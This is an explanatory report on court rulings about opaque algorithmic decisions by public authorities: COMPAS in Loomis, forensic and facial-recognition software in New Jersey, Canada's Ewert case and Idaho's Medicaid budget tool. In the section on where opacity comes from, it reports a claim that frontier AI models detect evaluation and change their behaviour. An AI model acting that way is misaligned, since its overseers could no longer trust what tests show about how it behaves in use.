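# How courts have handled opaque algorithmic decisions, and what their rulings mean for governing opaque AI

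## How courts come to judge an algorithm, and what opacity means

Public authorities use software to set benefits, assign teachers to schools, score offenders and select people for investigation. Since about 2015, courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa have had to decide whether the results can stand when nobody can explain them. *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* (della Cananea, 2026) compares legal systems using the hypothetical case of Caio, a newly recruited school teacher. Caio ranked near the top, but the program that assigns posts sent him to a distant school he had not asked for and gave some lower-ranked colleagues their first choice. No official took part in the decision. Caio asked for the source code, the text of the program as its programmers wrote it, and the authority refused. His case closely resembles disputes that have reached courts in Italy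 and Spain.

A decision is opaque, as Caio's was, when the person affected, the official or the court cannot find out or follow what it rests on. A court hearing such a case must set a standard of intelligibility, which is how much somebody must be able to know or explain about the system before its decisions can stand. Legislatures have mostly left this standard to judges. Della Cananea finds that most of the countries he compares handle automated decisions through guidance, with little systematic legislation, so courts have filled the gaps. The Law Commission's *14th Programme of Law Reform* (2025) reports that England and Wales have no specific legal framework for automated decisions by the state, and the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) records a similar lack in New Zealand.

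### Where opacity comes from

Much of the writing on algorithmic opacity starts from a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell, a researcher on technology and society, who noticed that people were using "opacity" for three different problems. Danaher (2016), in *What's happening inside the black box*, calls them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity.

Opacity is intentional when a system's owner knows how it works but will not say, usually to protect a trade secret or to prevent gaming, in which people change what they feed in to get a result they do not deserve. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that courts should accept neither reason at face value. Disclosure makes gaming a serious threat only if the software relies on a loose proxy for what its designers want to measure, if people can change the feature in question (they cannot change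 their age, for example), if the change is worth making, and if it leaves them no more deserving than before. A government that paid a firm to build a custom system has already paid for the invention, so the firm has little need for trade secrecy to earn its money back. The trade secret argument is stronger when the government buys an off-the-shelf product.

Even if Caio had won access to the source code, he might not have understood it, because most people cannot read code. Burrell counts this lack of technical knowledge as a separate source of opacity. A court can overcome it if someone pays for an expert. Chesterman (2020), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, points out that judges have long turned to experts on complicated matters, and that they can also order owners to produce what they would rather keep secret.

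An order or an expert helps less with the complexity of models that a computer has learned from data. Such a model may weigh thousands of properties at once, and the combination that predicts best need not match any concept a person would use. Burrell, quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), writes that the mathematics does not fit "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Chesterman sees three ways out: finding new forms of explanation, accepting that some decisions will go unexplained, or refusing to let machines make them. Cofone and Strandburg think people overstate the problem, since a developer can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable system, such as its training data and main design choices. That is true, but Caio may learn about the system this way without learning anything about his own posting.

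Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, hypothesizes that the kind of opacity changes as systems grow more capable. His low-end example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely American defendants are to reoffend. It is opaque because its workings are a trade secret, and forced disclosure could remove that opacity. His high-end example is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Recent ones can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to their internals is not enough to establish how they will act in use. Rost bases the hypothesis on six governance arrangements that he rated alone.

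A claimant often cannot tell from outside which kind of opacity they face. Tomlinson and Kazim (2021), in *Law Commission Consultation*, describe a Home Office program that sorted couples into red and green, with red meaning that officials should investigate the marriage as a possible sham. Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian people seemed more likely than others to face investigation. The Home Office had not disclosed the criteria despite repeated requests from Public Law Project, the charity for which Tomlinson and Kazim were writing. The program might have used a checklist that any couple would understand, or a model that its own operators could not follow.

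Officials can also be opaque, as *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) acknowledges, but a court can question them. The paper notes that people often take technology to be more objective than a human decision-maker, which makes them less likely to challenge it. A flaw in a program can also affect everyone it processes, not just the files one clerk handles.

### The kinds of software in the cases

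A rule-based system, such as Caio's, applies rules that people wrote. Caio's goes down the ranking, matches each teacher's preferences to the posts still open, and stops when it has filled them all. In principle, anyone with the rules and the inputs could work out the answer by hand. In practice this can be much harder because, as Danaher notes, large teams often cobble programs together from older code. Programmers can also misread the statute they are translating into code.

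To build a statistical score, a statistician or a computer searches records of past cases for facts that tended to go with some outcome, such as a new arrest, and gives each fact a weight. In the simplest version, the software multiplies a new person's facts by those weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a number or a band. When the outcome is something the person might do, such as reoffending or committing fraud, the result is called a risk score. COMPAS, for example, gives risk scores from 1 to 10. Although the arithmetic may fit on a page, a high score means only that people with similar records often reoffended, and using it against a particular defendant requires a further argument.

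A self-learning system derives its decision rules from data, without a person writing them, and the rules may change as new data arrive. The distinction between these systems and statistical scores is blurred, since a computer may also have chosen a score's weights. Courts are mainly concerned with whether anyone can still read the rules. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini (2026) describes the difficulty as one of legal reasoning. An official traditionally applies a rule to a set of facts to reach a conclusion. With machine learning, the conclusion comes first, and the authority and the court have to work back to reasons that could justify it. She therefore wants authorities to monitor the pattern of results over many cases as well as defend individual decisions.

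Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn from data, but their developers do not build them for one kind of decision. A developer first trains the model on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trains it to follow instructions. An official can give the model a file and ask in ordinary language for a recommendation. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish these generative systems from predictive ones, which classify or score people, and from agentic ones, which carry out a series of decisions on an operator's behalf. A risk score comes without reasons, but a language model will write them out if someone asks, which is new for courts. Those reasons may look like the ones administrative law has always required, but whether they reflect what produced the result is a separate question of fact.

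### The legal grounds

Claimants mostly have to rely on law developed for human officials, most obviously the duty to give reasons. In many countries an authority must state the facts and the law behind a decision. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012) requires EU institutions to give reasons, and also grants people the right to be heard and to see their file. Ferrari Zumbini reports that nearly all the legal systems in her comparison would find a refusal unlawful if its only stated reason was the algorithm's output. The remedy varies, however. An English court may let the authority supply better reasons during the lawsuit, whereas an Italian court would annul the decision regardless.

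In the United States, the main ground for challenging these decisions is procedural due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair chance to be heard before the state takes away liberty or property. For example, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a case history by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, reports that after 2018 Arkansas brought in a system that found 30 percent of the people in a home care programme wholly ineligible, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. The group's founder, Kevin De Liban, had earlier fought the cuts as a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas.

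Equality of arms is the fair-trial principle that neither side may be at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. It is relevant to opaque programs when the state has the program and knows how it works, while the other side must argue from the output alone.

Claimants can also rely on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. An interference with private life must have a basis in law and be proportionate, so a claimant can challenge a system because the law places too few limits on how it gathers or combines personal data, without showing that it made an error. Tomlinson and Kazim cite such challenges to police facial recognition in Wales and to a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

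Data protection law comes closest to a rule about algorithms as such. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception allows such a decision, the safeguards include at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the outcome. Other articles of the GDPR entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Déjà vu* treats the two rights to an explanation as complementary. Neither right is settled, and *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) found that courts and data protection authorities across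 the EU were still working out whom the GDPR right covers, what an explanation must contain and how to weigh it against competing interests. British law has also changed, and after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 the data protection regulator, the ICO, consulted on new guidance about automated decisions (ICO, 2026).

People can usually make a freedom of information request without having a personal stake or having had a decision go against them. France has treated the source code of administrative algorithms as an administrative document since 2016. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court granted the non-profit Civio access to the code of a program that checks eligibility for a welfare subsidy. A successful requester gets a document, but the program's decisions stand until someone challenges them on another ground.

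Many claimants also allege discrimination or irrationality. These claims are more about what the software did than whether anyone could understand it, but opacity makes them harder to prove.

### What a court can demand

Caio wanted the source code, publication of the criteria and parameters, and human oversight of the result. Together, these cover about half of what a court might require.

Source code lets an expert check whether a rule-based program does what the law requires. It is less useful for a learned model, whose behaviour depends far more on numbers acquired in training than on the code around them. Ferrari Zumbini also warns that an authority can overwhelm people by disclosing everything.

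*A general account of the logic* tells people which data and criteria the system uses, and perhaps how much weight each carries. The EU's highest court has leaned toward this kind of explanation under the GDPR. Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, reads the ruling as requiring an explanation that people can understand, but not in-depth technical information. He calls this a pyrrhic victory because it both strengthens and weakens people's ability to assess the system for themselves.

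*Reasons in the individual case* connect that logic to one person's facts. They can take the form of a counterfactual explanation, which states how different data about the person would have changed the result, for example, "With an income 200 euros lower, you would have qualified."

*The means to test the system* give a claimant more than an explanation. The claimant's expert might run the program with altered inputs, or compare the logged steps of a decision with the official version. Contestation, or challenging a decision with evidence, often depends on such tests, because a person who has only heard the authority's reasons has little to set against them. It also requires records, so *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) recommends logging the whole process around a model, including the human steps.

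Evidence of reliability is available even for a system that nobody can read. Chesterman draws a comparison with medicine, where regulators approve a drug based on trials without knowing exactly how it works. He doubts that the comparison holds for law, which expects an assessment of the particular case rather than a prediction from a larger set of cases. Cofone and Strandburg propose a more limited use for error rates. If errors fall more heavily on one group, or run mostly in one direction, the authority should have to justify the pattern or disclose more. Publishing the rates does not help anyone game or copy the system.

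*Human review* puts a person between the output and the decision. German law permits a fully automated administrative decision only where the authority has no discretion to exercise. But a reviewer who cannot follow the software can do little except trust it, and people are known to trust computers too much. Conticelli (2026) therefore writes of meaningful oversight in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, and lists it with the right to be heard and adequate reasons among the safeguards that automation can erode.

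When an algorithm's owner claims secrecy, a court can also use closed review, in which the judge or a regulator inspects the material but the claimant does not see it. This protects the owner's secrets, though it means the claimant has to rely on someone else to spot any errors.

### Who can sue, and whose ruling counts

Courts usually examine an algorithm only when someone with a legal interest brings a claim, normally against a decision that an authority has already taken. Sometimes, though, a constitutional court reviews a statute directly, or national law lets an association sue on behalf of the public. A person who never learns that a program flagged them will not bring a case, and Tomlinson and Kazim observed in 2021 that nobody outside the British government knew the full range of its automated decisions. The rulings are therefore an unrepresentative sample. They probably over-represent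 systems that cut something people notice, such as a monthly payment, and under-represent less visible systems used to choose whom to watch.

The Law Commission calls judicial review, the procedure English courts use to examine official decisions, "not well-suited" to automated ones. Judges in such cases work mainly from written evidence and ask whether the authority acted lawfully, which can make faults in a program hard to find.

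A ruling's effect on later cases depends on the court's rank. A trial court establishes the facts and decides between the parties; other judges may find its reasoning persuasive but in general need not follow it. In common law countries, the rulings of higher courts bind lower courts, but Chesterman notes that only the legal basis of the decision is binding. A remark about transparency that the judges did not need to reach their result has less force. In continental Europe, precedent is formally weaker, though lower courts tend to follow the supreme administrative courts. The EU's Court of Justice is outside these national hierarchies. National courts send it questions of EU law, and courts in all member states must follow its interpretation.

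A ruling's weight depends on the level of the court that issued it, which may not be clear from the court's name. The District Court of The Hague, whose 2020 ruling against the Dutch welfare-fraud system is among the best known in the field, is a trial court. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, TechTonic Justice reports that opponents of an earlier Arkansas algorithm won both in a federal trial court and, unanimously, in the Arkansas Supreme Court. Only the state supreme court's ruling binds the state's other courts. Appeals can also reverse a result. The High Court upheld the Welsh police's use of facial recognition in 2019, but the Court of Appeal found it unlawful a year later. When nobody appeals, which may be only because the government preferred to drop the system, the trial court's ruling stands without a higher court reviewing its reasoning.

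## Loomis and secret software in criminal cases

The best-known American ruling on a risk score came from Wisconsin's highest court, in the case of Eric Loomis. Prosecutors charged him with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement allowed the judge to consider the other three charges at sentencing. The presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender, included Loomis's COMPAS results. They put him at high risk on all three of the tool's scales, which cover reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

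Wisconsin's corrections department had warned in the same report that the scores were not a guide to whether an offender should go to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in prison.

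Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method of weighing facts and turning them into scores as a trade secret. David Thompson, an expert for the defence, testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge denied Loomis's request, and the court of appeals sent the case to the Wisconsin Supreme Court without deciding it. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without a dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and the Wisconsin ruling binds only that state's courts.

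### The three due process arguments

Loomis first argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how COMPAS produced it. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, where the US Supreme Court threw out a death sentence in 1977 because the judge had used material that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It included 21 questions and answers about his record, one of which gave his number of previous arrests as 12. He could correct a wrong answer, or point to other facts suggesting the scores were too high.

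This amounts to a right to check the inputs. If Northpointe had weighted the arrests badly, the score could have been wrong even if every answer on the sheet was correct, and neither Loomis nor the judge could have noticed. Neither knew the weights, which may have been fair between them but did not make the score more accurate.

Loomis's second argument was that a sentence must fit the individual, while COMPAS describes groups. Northpointe acknowledged in its own guide that COMPAS describes groups. The corrections department gave the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision, who would score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. The court accepted that a sentence based mainly on such a score would raise a due process problem. But it reasoned that the score gave judges more information when used as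 one factor among several, and it expected them to disregard the score when it did not fit the defendant.

Loomis's third objection was to the use of gender. He thought COMPAS might count being male as a risk factor, whereas the State said the tool only compared men with other men and women with other women. The court could not find out who was right because COMPAS's method was a trade secret. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate either way, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. A claim under equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified differences in treatment, might have been harder to answer, but Loomis did not make one.

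The trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS helped the State a great deal. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the tool. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not rely on it. This distinction is hard to apply because a factor that a judge weighs will sometimes tip a close case, and then it seems to have determined the result.

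### Warnings as a remedy

The court limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Within those limits, the score can help them divert low-risk offenders from prison or set the conditions of probation.

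Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
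- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by corrections departments about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Some of these warnings are useful. A judge who learns that nobody has tested the tool on Wisconsin's population has a reason to give it less weight, and the court said that this warning should change once someone does the study. The warning about secrecy is less useful because a judge who reads it learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. The court also offered no evidence that judges who read the warnings would use the scores differently. The judge who sentenced Loomis had not known of these cautions, and the court let the sentence stand because he had said that the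 score made no difference.

Justice Abrahamson, who joined the ruling, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, without explanation, although she wrote that it "needed all the help it could get". She would have required sentencing judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would ask more of judges than reading a warning, but they would still have to assess the tool without its formula. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a 2016 law journal note, goes further, arguing that the court failed to protect due process.

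Abrahamson also cited a study in which a model using just four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. If that is right, Wisconsin gained little accuracy by using secret software and could have used a simple formula instead.

The warning about minority offenders drew partly on an analysis that the news organisation ProPublica had published seven weeks before the ruling. ProPublica had obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and checked whether the defendants reoffended within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe replied that a given rating corresponded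 to a similar likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Among people rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures were correct. Black defendants in the data had a higher overall rate of recorded reoffending, and with such a difference, an imperfect score that predicts equally well for both groups will generally have different error rates for each. The episode also showed that outsiders can test a secret tool if they have enough scores and outcomes. A single defendant can't do this, because they have only one score and its outcome isn't yet known.

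### Rulings that gave defendants more

In *State v. Walls* (2017), a year after *Loomis*, the Kansas Court of Appeals overturned a sentence because the defendant had not been allowed to see his full risk assessment. John Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and his presumptive sentence was probation. He scored as high risk on a questionnaire called the LSI-R, which allowed the judge to put him under the stricter of two kinds of supervision. His lawyer asked to see the assessment and received only the cover page, with numbers under general headings. The court held that both a state statute and procedural due process entitled Walls to see the questions, his answers and the points for each.

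*Walls* and *Loomis* are closer than they appear. Walls won access to his questions and answers, which Loomis already had, and to the score for each item. The court expressly excluded proprietary material from its order because Walls had not asked for any. The LSI-R also mattered more to the result in *Walls*, since Kansas law allowed the stricter supervision only for people whom the tool rated as at least moderate risk, so the judge could hardly have said that the score made no difference. *Walls* has little force as precedent because it is an unpublished ruling from an intermediate court.

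Defendants in New Jersey have obtained much more, starting with a murder case. In 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police recovered guns and a ski mask, but some of the DNA on them was too scant or too mixed for ordinary analysis. The State sent the data to a private firm, Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, a measure of how much better the data fit if the suspect contributed DNA than if an unrelated person did. The program linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and the mask. His lawyers asked for the source code, and the trial judge refused. Forensic Magazine, in *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, reported that the refusal was in line with rulings in other states, where courts had protected the code as a trade secret.

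The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It reasoned that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, and that a protective order limiting who may see the code can do that without keeping it from the defence. To see the code, a defendant must first show a "particularized need". The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including any expert support; how specific it is; how the court could protect the owner's property; and anything else particular to the case.

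The judges had practical reasons to think a review of the code would be worthwhile. An earlier order by the state's supreme court had led outside reviewers to find significant errors in a breathalyser's code. A review of a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions found that it did not work as intended. The New Jersey Appellate Division also cited coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, but STRmix's maker published a correction saying that several briefs in the case had misdescribed the software (STRmix, 2021).

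Two years later the same court extended the principle to software that the State did not plan to mention at trial. A robber pistol-whipped an employee at a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and escaped with $8,950. A state police centre ran an image from the security footage through facial recognition and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective picked out Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees, one of whom was not there during the robbery, chose his photograph from a set of six.

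Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the software's name, source code and error rates, the edited versions of the image, the full list of candidates and the analyst's qualifications. The State handed over two. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that the evidence against Arteaga was the employees' identification and that the software had only supplied a photograph. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered the State to disclose all the remaining items. The court pointed out that if the software had picked the wrong man, the witnesses would have been choosing from photographs that did not include the robber. The list of candidates might also contain other suspects.

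The court took its argument for disclosing source code from *Pickett*, which concerned TrueAllele, a different kind of program. People wrote TrueAllele's mathematical model into its code, so an expert can compare the code with the model. Facial recognition software learns from examples, so its code reveals less. Arteaga's own expert called the training data critical, but the thirteen items did not include it.

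Arteaga gained little. The New Jersey Monitor reported in *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) that prosecutors said they could not supply the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children. A lawyer at the state public defender's office told the Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were not complying either.

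The New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *State v. Tybear Miles* in June 2026. An informant had watched footage recorded near a fatal shooting and identified a man he knew as "Fat Daddy". Police ran that man's Instagram photograph through facial recognition. One search ranked Tybear Miles eighth out of ten candidates, while another put five pictures of him in the top five places. No witness identified him as the gunman. The trial judge ordered the State to produce the same thirteen items as in *Arteaga*.

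The justices unanimously rejected this "mechanical application" of the earlier case. The State must disclose which tools it used and basic information about them, such as the version, known error rates, database and operator. It must also disclose how it used them, including the original and edited photographs and the matches. The court expected that most defendants in such cases would need at least this much for a fair trial. To get source code or other proprietary material, a defendant must show a particularized need, as in *Pickett*, and Miles's lawyer had admitted that he did not know whether the code would help. Requiring the basic information first makes sense because a defendant can use it to decide whether to ask for more. But the state police had told prosecutors that they had no record of any search in the case, and the New Jersey Supreme Court left it to the trial judge to decide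 what should happen if the State cannot produce the required information.

### Why evidence of guilt is easier to open up

The law of evidence is part of the explanation. A party that wants to present novel scientific evidence at an American trial must usually first persuade a judge that the method is sound. Prosecutors in New Jersey had to request such a hearing before using TrueAllele, and the judge could not properly assess the program while its code stayed secret. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail a similar test. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not consider his argument because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so the State never had to prove that COMPAS worked.

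The burden of proof also differs between trial and sentencing. At trial the State must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a flaw in the software can help the defence even if it falls well short of proving innocence. An offender challenging a Wisconsin sentence must show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on something improper, and the judge can answer that the sentence would have been the same without it. Pickett won access to the code even though two officers had seen the shooting and chased the gunmen, since the other evidence against him did not settle whether the DNA result was admissible.

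These differences explain the pattern better than they justify it. The US Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, and a year in prison harms a defendant equally whichever hearing it depends on. The defendants' requests may also explain some of the contrast. Loomis argued that judges should never consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, and a ruling for him would have barred that use throughout Wisconsin. Pickett and Arteaga asked for particular documents, which a judge can order disclosed without banning the software.

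### Reliability as an alternative to explanation

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, complained that nobody had shown that his risk assessments worked for Indigenous people, not that he could not understand them. The prison service had used five tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, all developed and tested on mostly non-Indigenous people. A statute required the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure its information about offenders was as accurate as possible. The trial judge found a breach of both the statute and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and the Federal Court of Appeal overturned both findings.

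In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada restored the finding on the statute by seven votes to two. The prison service had long known of concerns that its tools were culturally biased, but it kept using them without doing the research it could have done. The two dissenting judges read the statute as a duty to keep accurate records, which would require the service to record a test score correctly but not to check whether the test was any good.

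All nine judges rejected the Charter claims because Ewert had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, and he could hardly have had any, since the research did not exist. He won under the statute because it required the prison service to check the tools. In *Loomis*, the lack of a Wisconsin study led only to a warning, and the State could keep using COMPAS without such a study.

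Under a duty to validate, the owner can keep the formula secret while someone else checks the results. But a good average result is little help to a prisoner whose own score is wrong and who may need reasons to find the mistake. Somebody must also decide what counts as accurate, and the Broward County figures show that this choice is not purely technical. *Ewert* rests on the wording of a Canadian statute, so courts elsewhere would need a similar duty in their own law.

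Compliance has been slow. The Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada* recounts that the prison service closed Ewert's original complaint in 2005 with a promise to review the tools, and that two courts relied on this promise when they dismissed an earlier lawsuit. The service never completed the research. The Supreme Court of Canada declared that the service had broken the law but did not order it to stop using the tools. Six years later, the prison ombudsman was still examining the service's "(in)actions" in response to the ruling, according to the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-24*, and recommended better reporting of research on assessment tools. The service responded with the Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025). Its research has included Motiuk and Vuong's *Criminal risk index validation for Indigenous and non-Indigenous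 men*, but this is a validation study of an index of 38 criminal history indicators, not of any of the five tools that Ewert challenged.

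## Due process for care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas and teacher ratings in Houston

Ewert won because a Canadian statute required accurate information about prisoners. In the United States, people who lose a public benefit or a government job because of a formula can often challenge the decision under the Constitution, since procedural due process protects property as well as liberty. Property includes benefits that the law entitles a person to, such as Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities.

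To decide how much process the state owes, courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a US Supreme Court case of 1976. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a hearing, and the justices held that the government could stop the payments first and hear him afterwards. They weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the current procedures will take it away by mistake, and how far other procedures would reduce that risk
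- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of those other procedures

Suppose a formula cuts the care budget of a woman who needs help to eat and dress. Her interest is strong because the money may be what keeps her out of an institution. The risk of error depends partly on how good the formula is and partly on whether anyone can catch its mistakes. If the formula is secret, she cannot discover that it gives no weight to her inability to dress herself. The formula saves the government staff time, and a hearing before every cut would use up much of that saving. Printing the reasons for a cut would take far less time, because the computer has already calculated each item. On these facts, she has a stronger claim to an explanation than to a hearing before the cut.

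### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for institutional care. About 3,300 people were in the programme in 2013. Every year an assessor visits each of them, talks to a relative or guardian, and fills in a six-page inventory of needs. Software called the budget tool turns the answers into a budget, which limits the care the person can receive.

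The tool started everyone at the same amount, then added or subtracted money for each answer. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho gave the example of K.C., a plaintiff who started at $24,476.75. The software took off $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach her budget. Anyone could check this arithmetic. But the amounts came from a statistical model that the state's health department had built from past records, and no one could tell from K.C.'s calculation whether the model was any good.

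In July 2011 the department changed the model, saying it wanted to take account of where people lived. Judges Smith and Clifton record in the appeal ruling *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) that the starting amount fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, and that needing help with mobility no longer counted. A person's living situation could now add thousands of dollars, so a lower starting amount did not necessarily mean a lower budget. But many budgets fell that autumn, by as much as 42 percent according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, posted online in 2019. The complaint also alleges that the department called its methods "secrets". The department's notices stated the new amount but gave no reason for the cut.

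Twelve people sued in January 2012. The federal trial court soon restored their budgets. The two sides agreed to an injunction that barred the department from making more cuts until it sent court-approved notices and let the plaintiffs copy documents behind the calculations.

The department then drafted a notice that described the method in general terms and attached the person's own inventory and calculation. This was more than Loomis had received about his risk scores, but the court rejected it because a participant could follow the arithmetic and still not know why the total was lower than last year's. The assessor might have recorded an improvement, or the department might have changed the weights, and the participant would need different evidence to challenge each. The court rejected a second draft for the same reason in 2014 and extended the injunction to everyone in the programme.

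The department appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Idaho and eight other western states. It argued that a lower budget took nothing away until the department approved a smaller care plan, that nobody could expect a budget to last beyond the year, and that anyone dissatisfied could appeal. In June 2015 the judges rejected all three arguments. The budget capped the care plan, so a lower budget was already a loss. A yearly reassessment is a procedure, and the state cannot use its own procedures to narrow the right they affect. A person cannot contest a cut on appeal without knowing the reasons for it, so due process requires an agency to give its reasons in enough detail for the person to "prepare a responsive defense".

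The Ninth Circuit was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that the plaintiffs would probably win. Federal trial courts in the circuit still give weight to its reasoning about property and notice.

### What disclosure uncovered in Idaho

In March 2016, after considering the notices, Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the Idaho trial court examined the budget tool itself. The department had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the remainder, 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the department's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave one participant a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them, about a fifth of the original number. The court put the loss at 66 percent, apparently measuring from the records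 left after the first 1,300 were removed.

The department replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically significant result. Even if so, the results could be skewed if the missing records differed from the rest. The area around Caldwell had far too few records in the sample because of a change in how staff there kept their database, and amounts calculated without those people might not suit them. Judge Winmill also inferred from the number of known errors that there were probably others the department had not found.

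Department staff estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 percent of participants, or several hundred people. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but this did not help those whose budgets were too low. Staff could once reconsider the tool's figure on request, and they raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered before the department abolished the process. People with low budgets were presumably more likely to ask, so 62 percent is not an error rate for the whole programme. No one had a proper error rate, because the department had never checked how many budgets were insufficient. A manager testified that it had stopped plans for regular testing on legal advice because of the lawsuit.

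Even a perfectly clear budget notice would not have revealed these faults, because no individual's calculation showed that records had been discarded. The plaintiffs' side found them by obtaining the department's documents and questioning its principal research analyst, Derrick Snow, under oath. A later analysis found that the software had rejected the last 265 records because they lacked essential assessment data, which the department had not looked into when it built the tool. Such work is expensive. The court awarded the plaintiffs about $400,000 in lawyers' fees for four years of litigation, and remarked that understanding the tool had been crucial to their success.

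Judge Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, in violation of due process. He ordered the department to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. He did not require the tool to be perfect, and he did not say how to fix it, because the two sides' experts disagreed.

Appeals also mattered more because the tool was fallible, and Idaho's appeals process was weak. Staff could raise a budget only to protect "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the department had defined, and staff did not explain their refusals. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and service coordinators mostly went unpaid for helping with appeals. The judge required written standards for "health and safety" and required the department to find each person a suitable representative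 before it confirmed a cut.

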